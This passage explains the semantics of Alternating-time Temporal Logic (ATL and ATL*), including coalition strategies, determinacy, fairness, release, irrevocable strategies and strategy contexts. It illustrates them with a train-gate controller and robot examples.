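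Neither drone alone can guarantee a visit to all four locations. If drone 1 flies north first, drone 2 can still take either route, and if it also flies north first, the eastern location stays unvisited. The same problem arises if drone 1 flies east first. Together, the drones can guarantee a complete visit by taking different routes.

However, two joint strategies work. Drone 1 can fly north first and drone 2 east first, or the other way round. If drone 1 follows its part of one joint strategy while drone 2 follows its part of the other, both take the same route and the mission fails. A formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ requires only that a successful joint strategy exists. To conclude from it that the drones will succeed, one has to assume that they can find such a strategy and agree on it before they start.

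Once the members of a coalition have agreed on their strategies, they need no further communication, because with full observation every member sees the same history and can work out what the others will do next. *Tableaux like model checking on-the-fly for ATL+* (Cerrito, 2021) makes this explicit by defining a coalition's strategy as a single function that maps each history to a combination of actions, one for each member. We can split this function into one strategy per member, or combine separate strategies into one function, without changing any outcome set. But if the members observe different parts of the state, splitting may fail, because a member's action may depend on information it cannot see.

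The outcome set includes every combination of the outsiders' choices, whether they cooperate perfectly, pursue different goals or act without any plan. A coalition can therefore guarantee ψ only if its joint strategy works against coordinated opposition, even when the outsiders are not coordinating.

### Why it does not help to see past actions

A history lists the states that have occurred, but not the actions that led from one to the next. Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish sequences of joint actions from sequences of states, since several sequences of joint actions can produce the same sequence of states. In the structure S*, for example, if process a leaves x false at 00 and the next state is again 00, the states alone are not enough to tell whether the environment chose "make y false" or "copy the new x".

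A strategy that also uses past actions can distinguish these cases. For example, process a could keep x false forever after "make y false" and set x to true after "copy the new x". But in ATL*, this extra information never allows agents to guarantee anything more.

Suppose that a coalition has a joint plan τ that uses past actions and guarantees some path formula ψ. We can turn it into an ordinary joint strategy that uses only states. After each history, the members assume one sequence of joint actions that fits τ and the states so far, and they take the actions that τ gives for that sequence. When they see the next state, they extend the assumed sequence by a joint action that agrees with τ and leads to this state. At least one such joint action exists, because the one actually taken does both. If there are several, they use the first on a list they agreed on in advance.

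The new strategy guarantees everything that τ guaranteed, even if the members are wrong about what the outsiders did. Every path it allows comes with a sequence of joint actions that could have occurred under τ, so the new outcome set is a subset of the old one, and ψ is true on every path in it. In the example, process a can assume every time that the environment chose "make y false", and keep x false.

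This argument depends on two features of the standard semantics. Formulas describe states and not actions, so two action sequences that produce the same sequence of states satisfy the same formulas. All agents also see the full current state, so they can't learn anything more about it from past actions.

Merging two states from which a game continues in exactly the same way can eliminate its Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Model checkers routinely merge such states to save work. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example with three players in which player 1 wants p to become true at some point, player 2 wants the same for q, and player 3 wants to prevent both. With strategies based on state histories, the game has a Nash equilibrium before two such states are merged and none afterwards.

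An equilibrium may rely on the threat that the other players will punish anyone who deviates. If deviations by two players lead to the same state, the others cannot tell from the state history whom to punish. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore propose three other models of strategies, under which merging equivalent states neither creates nor destroys equilibria.

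## The language of ATL* and when a formula is true

A joint strategy works if every path in its outcome set has the property the coalition wants. To express this, ATL* needs both formulas that are true or false along a path and formulas that are true or false at a state.

### State formulas and path formulas

A state formula has one of these forms:

- p, a proposition
- ¬φ or φ₁ ∨ φ₂, where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are state formulas
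- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, where A is a coalition and ψ is a path formula

A path formula has one of these:

- φ, any state formula
- ¬ψ or ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂, where ψ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are path formulas
- Xψ or ψ₁ U ψ₂, again for path formulas

The formulas of ATL* are the state formulas. For example, ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F grant, where ctr is the gate controller, is a state formula, but F grant alone is not, because it may be true on one path from a state and false on another. The remaining operators are defined as the usual abbreviations.

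In the truth clauses, λ is a path and λ≥i is λ with its first i states removed, so λ≥0 is λ.

| Formula | Condition for truth |
|---|---|
| p at q | the labelling lists p at q |
| ¬φ at q | φ is false at q |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ at q | φ₁ or φ₂ is true at q |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ at q | there is a joint strategy σ_A such that ψ is true on every path in out(q, σ_A) |
| a state formula φ on λ | φ is true at the first state of λ |
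| ¬ψ on λ | ψ is false on λ |
| ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ on λ | ψ₁ or ψ₂ is true on λ |
| Xψ on λ | ψ is true on λ≥1 |
| ψ₁ U ψ₂ on λ | for some i ≥ 0, ψ₂ is true on λ≥i, and ψ₁ is true on λ≥j for every j from 0 to i − 1 |

The temporal clauses refer to remaining paths, not single states, because ψ may itself be about the future. For example, the controller denies every request on the path (q₀ q₁)^ω. Every remaining path contains q₁, so F request is true on each of them, and GF request is therefore true on the whole path. GF grant is false because the path never reaches q₂.

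A formula that begins with a coalition operator is a state formula, so even inside a path formula its truth depends only on the state the path has reached. The coalition chooses a new strategy at that state, even if its agents already chose strategies for an enclosing coalition operator.

### The order of the quantifiers

The clause for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ first chooses a joint strategy and then considers all the paths it allows.

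The structures S⁺ and S* show why this order matters. In S*, but not in S⁺, the environment can guarantee at 00 that x and y will be equal in the next state, so ⟨⟨env⟩⟩X(x = y) is true there only in S*. With the quantifiers reversed, the formula would also be true at 00 in S⁺, because the environment could choose its strategy based on process a's, making y true if a makes x true and false otherwise.

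The reversed condition is therefore weaker. It describes what a coalition could achieve if it knew the others' plans, which is not enough for someone who has to build a controller in advance.

### ATL and CTL* as special cases

ATL is the fragment of ATL* in which every temporal operator comes directly after a coalition operator, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂), where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are ATL formulas. For example, ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate belongs to ATL, but ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩(GF request → GF grant) does not.

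Some formulas outside the fragment have equivalents inside it. For instance, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F p₁ ∧ F p₂) is equivalent to

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F((p₁ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p₂) ∨ (p₂ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p₁)),

because a coalition that has to reach both p₁ and p₂ must reach one of them while it can still reach the other. The formula about requests and grants has no such equivalent. Alur and colleagues point out that in a structure with one agent it amounts to the CTL* formula ∃(FG ¬request ∨ GF grant), which CTL cannot express.

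With a single agent, ATL* is CTL*. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ is the path quantifier ∃ because each of the agent's strategies produces one path, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is ∀ because the empty coalition allows all paths. Likewise, ATL with a single agent is CTL.

In a structure with more agents, ⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩ means ∃, where Σ is the set of all agents, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ still means ∀. At the crossing, ⟨⟨train, ctr⟩⟩F in_gate is equivalent to ∃F in_gate only because the train and the controller are the only agents. If the gate mechanism were a third agent, the two formulas could have different truth values.

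### Evaluating formulas at the crossing

Here are the truth values of six formulas in the four states of the train example.

| Formula | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X out_of_gate | true | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate | true | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F grant | false | true | true | false |
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩(GF request → GF grant) | true | true | true | true |
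| ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate | false | false | true | true |
| ⟨⟨train, ctr⟩⟩F in_gate | true | true | true | true |

At q₀, for example, the controller cannot guarantee a grant, because the train may never request one. At q₂, the controller can no longer keep the train out.

Alur and colleagues combine such formulas into requirements on the whole system. One is that whenever the train is outside and has no permission to enter, the controller can keep it outside:

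⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out_of_gate ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate).

The left side of the implication is true only at q₀ and q₁, and the table shows that the right side is true at both, so the requirement holds at every state. Another requirement is that a train outside the gate can eventually make a request, and that the controller then decides whether to grant it. The formula for the controller's decision is ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G ¬grant, which is true at q₁. It means that the controller can achieve either goal, though not both together, and so has a choice.

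### Two abilities do not make one strategy

Even compatible goals may need different strategies. The controller can enforce GF request → GF grant from q₀ by always granting requests, because every visit to q₁ then leads to q₂, where grant is true. It can enforce G out_of_gate by always denying them.

No strategy of the controller enforces both goals. If the controller grants a request after some history that can occur, the train may enter, and G out_of_gate fails. If it never grants one, a train that requests entry at every opportunity visits q₁ infinitely often, whether the controller denies or delays, so there are infinitely many requests and no grants. The goals are compatible, because both are true on the path where the train stays at q₀ forever, and the train can enforce this path on its own by never requesting entry.

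So ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ₁ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ₂ does not imply ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂), although the converse holds. For disjunction, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ₁ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ₂ implies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂), but the converse fails. For example, every strategy of the controller guarantees F request ∨ G ¬request at q₀, but none guarantees either disjunct, because the train decides which one comes true.

The same distinction matters when goals are numerical. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives every state a weight and defines the mean payoff of a path as the long-run average of its weights (the lower limit, if the average does not converge). In the paper's smallest example, a single agent chooses once between two states that it can never leave. In one, p is true and the weight is 0, and in the other, p is false and the weight is 1. The agent can enforce G p and can enforce a mean payoff of at least 1, but not both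 together.

Najib's warehouse example shows how large the gap can be between what a coalition can guarantee for each goal separately and for both together. Two robots deliver pallets from a left and a right loading bay, which feed separate production lines. Each delivery adds 4 to the payoff of the line it supplies. Other traffic can force a recovery step before each delivery, which takes 1 from both lines' payoffs. If the robots always serve the left bay, its line gets at least 4 − 1 = 3 every three steps, an average of 1, and the right line can get the same if they always serve the right bay. But no joint strategy guarantees both lines an average of more than 1/3, which they get if the robots alternate. Najib therefore attaches the payoff condition to the coalition operator itself, so that one strategy has to meet both the temporal goal and the numerical one, because checking the two abilities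 separately would give the wrong answer.

Coalition operators also differ from the necessity operator of ordinary modal logic because a coalition may be able to ensure each of two formulas but not both together. If φ → χ and φ are both necessary, so is χ. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) notes that this rule fails in Coalition Logic, which is essentially ATL with X as its only temporal operator. At q₁, the controller can ensure that grant → in_gate is true in the next state by denying the request, which makes grant false. It can instead ensure that grant is true in the next state, but it cannot ensure that in_gate is true there.

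### When coalitions can combine their abilities

Abilities do add up when they belong to coalitions with no common member. If A and B are disjoint, then

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ₁ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ₂ implies ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂).

This property is called superadditivity. To prove it, suppose σ_A guarantees ψ₁ and σ_B guarantees ψ₂. Since no agent belongs to both coalitions, the two joint strategies together give every member of A ∪ B exactly one strategy. Adding agents to a coalition never adds paths to its outcome set, so every path in the combined outcome set is in both out(q, σ_A) and out(q, σ_B). Both ψ₁ and ψ₂ are therefore true on every such path.

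For example, at q₀ the train can enforce F request and the controller can enforce G ¬grant, so together they can enforce F request ∧ G ¬grant. The proof fails if an agent belongs to both coalitions, because that agent might need two different strategies, as the controller does when it tries to both answer requests and keep the train out.

Superadditivity also rules out conflicting guarantees. If A could enforce ψ and the agents outside A could enforce ¬ψ, all of them together could enforce ψ ∧ ¬ψ. This is impossible because an outcome set always contains at least one path.

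Coalition Logic also has the axiom that if the empty coalition cannot ensure ¬φ in the next state, then all agents together can ensure φ there. Unlike superadditivity, this axiom depends on deterministic transitions. If the gate sometimes jams when the controller tries to reopen it, then at q₃ the train and the controller cannot ensure that the train is out in the next state, even though the empty coalition cannot ensure that it will still be on the crossing.

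### The dual operator, and games that neither side can win

Aψ is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ. Alur and colleagues explain that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means A can enforce ψ, and Aψ means A cannot avoid ψ. At q₂, for instance, ctrG out_of_gate is true because the controller cannot make the train enter, and ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate is false because the controller cannot stop the train from entering.

Written out, Aψ means that every joint strategy of A leaves at least one path on which ψ is true. Equivalently, whatever strategy A adopts, the other agents have a response that makes ψ true. This is the reversed order of quantifiers, seen from the side of the others. So if the agents outside A can enforce ψ, then A cannot avoid ψ. The converse can fail, as an example by Alur and colleagues shows. At a state s, agent 1 chooses a row and agent 2 a column, and each of the four combinations leads to a different state:

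| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | s₁, p is true | s₂, p is false |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | s₃, p is false | s₄, p is true |

Agent 1 wants the actions to match and agent 2 wants them to differ. Each row contains a state where p is false, so agent 1 cannot enforce p, and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p is false at s. Each column contains a state where p is true, so agent 2 cannot avoid p, which makes ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬p false and ⟦2⟧X p true. The introduction to the 2002 article nevertheless takes ⟦a⟧Gφ to mean that all agents except a can enforce Gφ. That is correct only in structures where one side can always enforce its goal.

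In turn-based structures, either A can enforce ψ or the other agents can enforce ¬ψ, so ⟦A⟧ means the same as ⟨⟨Σ∖A⟩⟩. Games with this property are called determined. Donald Martin proved that turn-based games are determined for a very broad class of goals, the Borel sets, which includes every goal that an ATL* path formula can express. So at the crossing, if the controller cannot force the train to enter, the train can stay out.

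Simultaneous choice does not always destroy determinacy. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, look at the table of joint actions at each state. They call a table determined if, whichever outcomes count as wins for the row player, either some row contains only wins or some column contains only losses. The matching table fails this test, and so does the table for the two robots and the carriage. This one passes:

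| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | x | x | z |
| **Row 2** | x | y | y |
| **Row 3** | z | y | z |

Each row and each column leaves out exactly one outcome. If at least two of the three outcomes are wins for the row player, some row contains only wins. Otherwise at least two are losses, and some column contains only losses. Neither player can force a particular outcome, but one of them can always force a win. Bordais and colleagues proved that if all the tables in a two-player game are determined, the whole game is determined for every Borel goal. Any table that is not determined can produce an undetermined game, even if the game has no other real choices. Their theorem also applies to ATL*, because A and the remaining agents can be treated as two players.

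### Random play

If the matching game instead returns to s after every mismatch, agent 1 can keep trying, but ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F p is still false. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, describe this game as a snowball fight. In each round, player 1 throws a snowball at the left or the right window while player 2 stands behind one of them. An ATL* strategy for player 1 determines each throw from the history, so for any such strategy, player 2 has a strategy that dodges every throw.

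If player 1 tosses a coin before each throw, player 2 is hit with probability 1/2 in every round, whatever she does. She escapes n throws with probability 1/2ⁿ, so player 1 eventually hits her with probability 1, after two rounds on average. The path on which every throw misses is still possible, but it has probability 0. The truth clause for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F p requires success on every path, so allowing random strategies without changing the clause would not make the formula true.

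de Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of success:

- **Sure:** the player reaches the target on every path.
- **Almost sure:** the player reaches it with probability 1.
- **Limit sure:** for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy that reaches it with probability greater than 1 − ε.

Another snowball game shows the difference between the last two. Player 1 hides behind a hill and wants to run home, and player 2 has a single snowball. If he runs as she throws, she hits him. If she throws while he hides, he is safe from then on. Suppose he runs in each round with a small probability p. She can hit him only if he runs in the round she picks, so he gets home with probability at least 1 − p. He can make this as close to 1 as he likes by lowering p, but he cannot reach 1, because at some point he has to run while she may still have the snowball.

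Standard ATL* counts a strategy as successful only if it succeeds in every possible outcome. This is appropriate when a single failure is unacceptable, but it greatly understates what player 1 can do in the window game. Randomising does not help in turn-based games with a target to reach. For example, a train that chooses its moves at random still cannot get past a controller that denies every request.

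### Fairness at the crossing

What the train can do is to rely on an assumption about the controller. ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate is false at q₀ because the controller may deny or delay forever, and a fairness constraint can exclude such behaviour. Alur and colleagues define a constraint by choosing an agent and marking some of its actions. The constraint is enabled at a position of a path if a marked action is available there, and taken if the next step could result from a marked action. They then distinguish two standards:

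- **Weak fairness:** if the constraint is enabled at every position from some point on, it is taken infinitely often.
- **Strong fairness:** if the constraint is enabled infinitely often, it is taken infinitely often.

Suppose the marked action is the controller's grant at q₁. Two paths on which the train never enters show the difference:

| Path | Weakly fair | Strongly fair |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (q₁)^ω: the controller delays forever | no | no |
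| (q₀ q₁)^ω: the controller denies every request | yes | no |

When the controller denies a request, the system returns to q₀, where no grant is available. The constraint is therefore never continuously enabled, so weak fairness does not require a grant, and the train still has no winning strategy. Under strong fairness, the train can win by requesting entry whenever possible and entering once it receives a grant. If no grant ever came, the system would visit q₁ infinitely often without one, which strong fairness excludes.

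ATL needs a modified semantics for this, which Alur and colleagues call Fair ATL. ATL* can express the assumption in the formula itself. In this model, a grant is available exactly where request is true, and the controller has just granted a request exactly where grant is true. Strong fairness is therefore GF request → GF grant, the same formula that the controller can enforce by always granting. Then

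⟨⟨train⟩⟩((GF request → GF grant) → F in_gate)

is true at q₀. With the weak assumption FG request → GF grant in its place, the formula is false.

Whether the strong assumption is reasonable depends on the real controller. A controller that grants each request with some fixed positive probability satisfies the assumption with probability 1. The assumption is unjustified if the controller works against the train.

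### Truth as a game

The strategic game inside ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ can also be part of a larger game about whether a formula is true. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, define such a game for ATL. Eloise begins as the verifier, who defends the formula, and Abelard as the falsifier, who attacks it. The form of the current formula determines what happens next:

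- **p:** the verifier wins if p is true at the current state, and otherwise the falsifier wins.
- **¬φ:** the players swap roles and continue with φ.
- **φ₁ ∨ φ₂:** the verifier picks the part to continue with.
- **⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ:** the verifier chooses actions for A, the falsifier then chooses actions for everyone else, and they continue with φ at the resulting state.
- **⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂):** they repeat such steps. Before each one, the verifier may stop and defend φ₂ at the current state, or the falsifier may stop and attack φ₁ there. If nobody ever stops, the verifier loses.

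The formula is true if and only if Eloise has a winning strategy in this game, and Goranko and colleagues proved that this agrees with the standard semantics of ATL. For example, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate, which is short for ⟨⟨train⟩⟩(true U in_gate), is false at q₀. Eloise chooses the train's actions and requests entry, Abelard denies the request, and the game returns to q₀. She can repeat this as often as she likes, but she loses because she never reaches a state where she can defend in_gate.

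Unlike the truth clause, the game does not require a player to present a complete strategy in advance. Another version also avoids infinite paths by making the player who would lose an endless game announce a time limit at the start. In a finite model a natural number is enough, and the verdicts stay the same. Goranko and colleagues compare this to replacing a while-loop with a for-loop. To attack ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate at q₀, Abelard would have to say how many steps he needs to get the train onto the crossing, and no number is large enough.

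The falsifier sees the verifier's actions before choosing his own, which gives him no advantage against a deterministic strategy. Najib warns that this does not extend directly to random strategies. In the window game, for example, player 2 would never be hit if she could see each throw before choosing where to stand.

### The missing dual of until

The original definition of ATL has only X, G and U as temporal operators. It lacks the dual of until, called release:

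φ R χ is short for ¬(¬φ U ¬χ).

The formula φ R χ means that χ stays true up to and including the first point where φ is true, or forever if φ never becomes true. At the crossing, grant R out_of_gate means that the train stays outside the gate at least until it has permission to enter.

In LTL, release can be defined with the other operators, because φ R χ is equivalent to Gχ ∨ (χ U (φ ∧ χ)). This also works for ∃(φ R χ) in CTL, because ∃ distributes over "or", so a path that satisfies the disjunction satisfies one of its parts. But ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ does not distribute over "or", because a coalition's strategy may lead to Gχ on some paths and to χ U (φ ∧ χ) on others. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(grant R out_of_gate) is true at q₀, because every path from q₀ satisfies grant R out_of_gate. But ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G out_of_gate is false there, since the train may enter, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(out_of_gate U (grant ∧ out_of_gate)) is false,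 since there may never be a grant.

In this example, a train that enters without a grant would give a path satisfying ¬grant U in_gate, so the problem can be avoided by writing the requirement as ¬⟨⟨train, ctr⟩⟩(¬grant U in_gate). The same method works for any coalition A in a turn-based structure, where A can enforce φ R χ if and only if the other agents cannot enforce ¬φ U ¬χ. Without determinacy this equivalence fails, because both sides may be unable to enforce their goals.

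*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* proves that no formula with only X, G and U is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ R χ) in all concurrent game structures. For every number i, the proof constructs two states, sᵢ and sᵢ′, that are identical except that agent 1 has one extra action at sᵢ′. By always taking this action, agent 1 can guarantee from sᵢ′ that a stays true until b is true, or forever if b never becomes true. From sᵢ, agent 1 cannot guarantee this release property, which is written b R (a ∨ b).

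The extra action does not help agent 1 with the other operators. It may keep the game at sᵢ′ forever, so it can guarantee an until goal only if the goal is already reached. It may also lead through a b-state to sᵢ₋₁, so it can guarantee an always goal only if agent 1 can also maintain that goal from sᵢ₋₁, in which case agent 1 does not need the extra action. As a result, all formulas of size at most i that use only X, G and U have the same truth value at sᵢ and sᵢ′. Any proposed translation of release has finite size, so it fails for some pair sᵢ and sᵢ′.

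Many researchers now include release in the definition of ATL. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) does so because ATL's original operators cannot express it, and defines Gφ as false R φ. Full ATL* does not need a separate release operator. Its path formulas may contain negation, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ R χ) can be written as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬(¬φ U ¬χ).

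## What happens to a strategy inside a nested formula

When one coalition operator contains another, the standard semantics discards all earlier strategies when it reaches the inner operator. *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) calls this kind of quantification "forgetful".

Agents that the inner operator does not name are then free again, even if they had a strategy a moment before. At the crossing, one might try to state that the controller has a policy under which the train can always get onto the crossing:

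⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate.

Such a policy exists, since the controller can grant every request. But the formula is false at q₀, because the controller is no longer bound by that policy under the inner operator and can deny the train's requests.

### An option that the controller never uses

The reset can also make a formula true. At q₁, where the train has made a request, take

⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩(G ¬grant ∧ G⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X grant).

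This means that the controller has a strategy under which it never grants the request, although at every moment it could do so in the next step. The formula is true at q₁, because the controller can delay forever. The only path is then (q₁)^ω, on which grant is always false but the controller could always make it true in the next step. Denying the request would not work, because it leads to q₀, where the controller cannot bring about a grant in one step.

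Now suppose that the controller stays bound by its delaying strategy inside the inner operator. The state after q₁ is then always q₁, so ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X grant is false at q₁ and the whole formula fails. No other strategy can make the formula true, in this model or any other, because a strategy that guarantees G ¬grant and remains in force keeps grant false in the next state.

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007), in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, find the standard verdict counterintuitive for agents that are committed to their strategies. Applied to the controller, their argument runs as follows:

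1. A strategy is a complete plan, which settles the agent's action after every history.
2. ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is certain to hold if the controller follows some such plan. Everything in ψ, including claims about ability, should therefore be judged on the assumption that the controller follows it.
3. Nobody can follow two plans that prescribe different actions after the same history.
4. Under the plan to delay forever, no grant ever comes next.
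5. So a controller that follows this plan is never able to grant the request, and the formula should be false.

The reply is that "will not" doesn't imply "cannot". Someone who has decided to stay at home all day can still leave the house. Similarly, granting is still available to the controller at q₁, and the formula correctly describes this option even though the controller never uses it. Ordinary logic treats repeated quantifiers the same way. In ∃x(x = 1 ∧ ∃x x = 0), x can take a new value under the inner ∃x, so the formula is true.

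The argument's weak point is its assumption that the plan constrains what the agent is able to do as well as the path. This is reasonable if the strategy is a program installed in the gate, since the gate can then do only what the program specifies, but an agent that merely intends to follow a strategy can change its mind. Ågotnes and colleagues describe both readings and do not call the standard one wrong. They consider commitment to a strategy more natural in controller synthesis, and in planning, where reaching one subgoal can make another unreachable.

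They also give an example of an agent a that doesn't always need a shared resource but wants to be able to get it whenever it does. If p means that a controls the resource, the obvious specification is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p. In their model, the agent can either wait or take the resource, and taking it gives the agent control for one step and never again. The formula is true at the start because the agent can stay able to take the resource by waiting forever, but then it never uses the resource.

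Binding the agent to its strategy correctly makes the formula false in this model, but the formula still doesn't have the intended meaning, because it now requires agent a to control the resource in every state after the first. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(need → X p), where the environment sets the proposition *need*, expresses that meaning without nesting.

### Irrevocable strategies

The most direct way to bind agents is to change the model. For a memoryless joint strategy σ_A, let M†σ_A be the model M with one change: at each state, each member of A has only the action that σ_A prescribes. In the logic IATL, which has the same formulas as ATL,

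M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ if and only if there is a memoryless σ_A such that M†σ_A, s ⊨ φ for every state s on every path in out(q, σ_A).

The conditions for X and U change in the same way. In standard ATL, φ is evaluated in M. Our example is equivalent to the ATL formula ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G(¬grant ∧ ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X grant), which is false at q₁ in IATL.

Memory now matters even for simple formulas. In standard ATL, ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X grant is true at q₁, since the controller can delay once and then grant. A memoryless controller that stays bound to its strategy cannot do this, because it must act the same way on both visits to q₁. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore define a second logic, MIATL, for strategies with perfect recall. The formula is true in MIATL, which unfolds the model into a tree whose nodes are histories and then applies the IATL definition to the tree.

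Naming an agent that is already bound has no effect, so inside ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the operator ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ means the same as ⟨⟨B∖A⟩⟩. Inside ⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩, every agent is bound and only one path remains, so one can delete all inner coalition operators and read the rest as an LTL formula.

Some familiar laws fail as a result. In a standard structure, if φ is possible in the next state, all agents together can ensure it. This still holds in IATL if φ is a proposition, but it can fail if φ means that all agents together can still choose whether r holds in the next state, written ⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩X r ∧ ⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩X ¬r. By committing to a strategy that reaches such a state, the agents give up the choice that φ requires them to have there.

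A more serious problem for verification is that merging equivalent states can change the truth value of a formula. In an example by Ågotnes and colleagues, agent 2 chooses between two states from which the game continues in the same way. At each, agent 1 decides whether p is true next. Agent 1 can commit to making p true after one choice and false after the other, which leaves the decision about p to agent 2. If the two states are merged, agent 1 has to commit to one value, with or without memory, and agent 2 has no influence over p. In standard ATL, the merger doesn't change the truth values of formulas.

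### Strategies that last until someone changes them

Under irrevocable strategies an agent can never change its plan, which is often too strict. In 2009, Brihaye, Da Costa, Laroussinie and Markey proposed a more flexible logic, ATL with strategy contexts. A context F, initially empty, records which agents currently have a strategy and what it is. The operator ⟨·A·⟩ gives each member of A a strategy, replacing any it already had, and leaves the other agents' strategies in force.

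Since strategies have memory, truth depends on the history h so far. After h and in context F, ⟨·A·⟩ψ is true if and only if A has a joint strategy σ_A such that ψ is true, in the updated context, on every continuation of h compatible with that context. The updated context consists of σ_A and the strategies in F of agents outside A. Another operator removes agents from the context, so the standard ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ can still be expressed by removing all agents and then applying ⟨·A·⟩ψ.

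This makes both readings of the example expressible. At q₁,

- ⟨·ctr·⟩(G ¬grant ∧ G⟨·ctr·⟩X grant) is true, because the inner operator gives the controller a new strategy;
- ⟨·ctr·⟩(G ¬grant ∧ G⟨·∅·⟩X grant) is false, because the empty coalition changes nothing and the controller keeps delaying.

The formula ⟨·ctr·⟩G⟨·train·⟩F in_gate now also correctly expresses the policy that lets the train in. It is true at q₀ because the controller continues to grant requests while the train chooses its strategy.

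With several agents, there may be no easy way round the problem in ATL*. Laroussinie, in a survey of temporal logics for games, considers a server S with clients A₁, …, Aₙ. The server should have one strategy under which each client that makes a request can get it granted. Three attempts in ATL* fail:

- ⟨⟨S⟩⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → ⟨⟨Aᵢ⟩⟩F grantᵢ) frees the server, so each client would have to force a grant from it.
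- ⟨⟨S⟩⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → ⟨⟨S, Aᵢ⟩⟩F grantᵢ) allows the server a different strategy for each client.
- ⟨⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ⟩⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → F grantᵢ) assumes that the clients all cooperate with each other.

With strategy contexts, the requirement is ⟨·S·⟩G ⋀ᵢ(reqᵢ → ⟨·Aᵢ·⟩F grantᵢ). The server commits to a strategy, and whenever a client makes a request, that client must have a strategy that eventually gets it granted, whatever the other clients do, while the server keeps following its own.

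Contexts also distinguish the two warehouse gates from the discussion of output sets, where robot a could open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot b. The formula

⟨·a·⟩(⟨·b·⟩X open ∧ ⟨·b·⟩X ¬open)

is true if delegation works and false if delegating always closes the gate. With ordinary coalition operators, the outer choice would have no effect, and the formula would be false in both versions because b can force neither result alone. Laroussinie and Markey use a similar pair of games to show that strategy contexts can separate structures that no ATL* formula can.

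### Game logic

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combines two quantifiers, "there is a joint strategy" and "on all paths it allows". Alur and colleagues had already proposed separating them in the 2002 article. In their game logic, ∃∃A is a single symbol for "there are strategies for the members of A". It applies to formulas about the tree of histories that remain possible under those strategies:

- ∃∃A. θ is true at q if and only if A has a joint strategy σ_A whose tree from q satisfies θ.
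- ∃ψ is true of a tree if and only if ψ is true on some infinite branch from its root, and ∀ψ if and only if ψ is true on all of them.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is then ∃∃A. ∀ψ. But one can also write

∃∃ctr. (∃F in_gate ∧ ∃G out_of_gate),

which means that the controller has a policy that allows the train to enter and also allows it to stay out forever. Always granting is such a policy. Alur and colleagues state that formulas of this kind, such as ∃∃a. (∃G p ∧ ∃G q), have no equivalent in ATL*.

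A path quantifier ranges only over the branches that the chosen strategy allows, so the strategy stays in force. The formula ∃∃ctr. ∀G(¬grant ∧ ∃X grant) is therefore false at q₁, because a strategy that always avoids grant allows no branch where grant holds next. A new strategy quantifier discards the earlier strategy and returns to the full model, so replacing ∃X grant with ∃∃ctr. ∀X grant makes the formula true. It also makes ∃∃A. ∃∃B. θ equivalent to ∃∃B. θ, since the second quantifier discards A's strategy.

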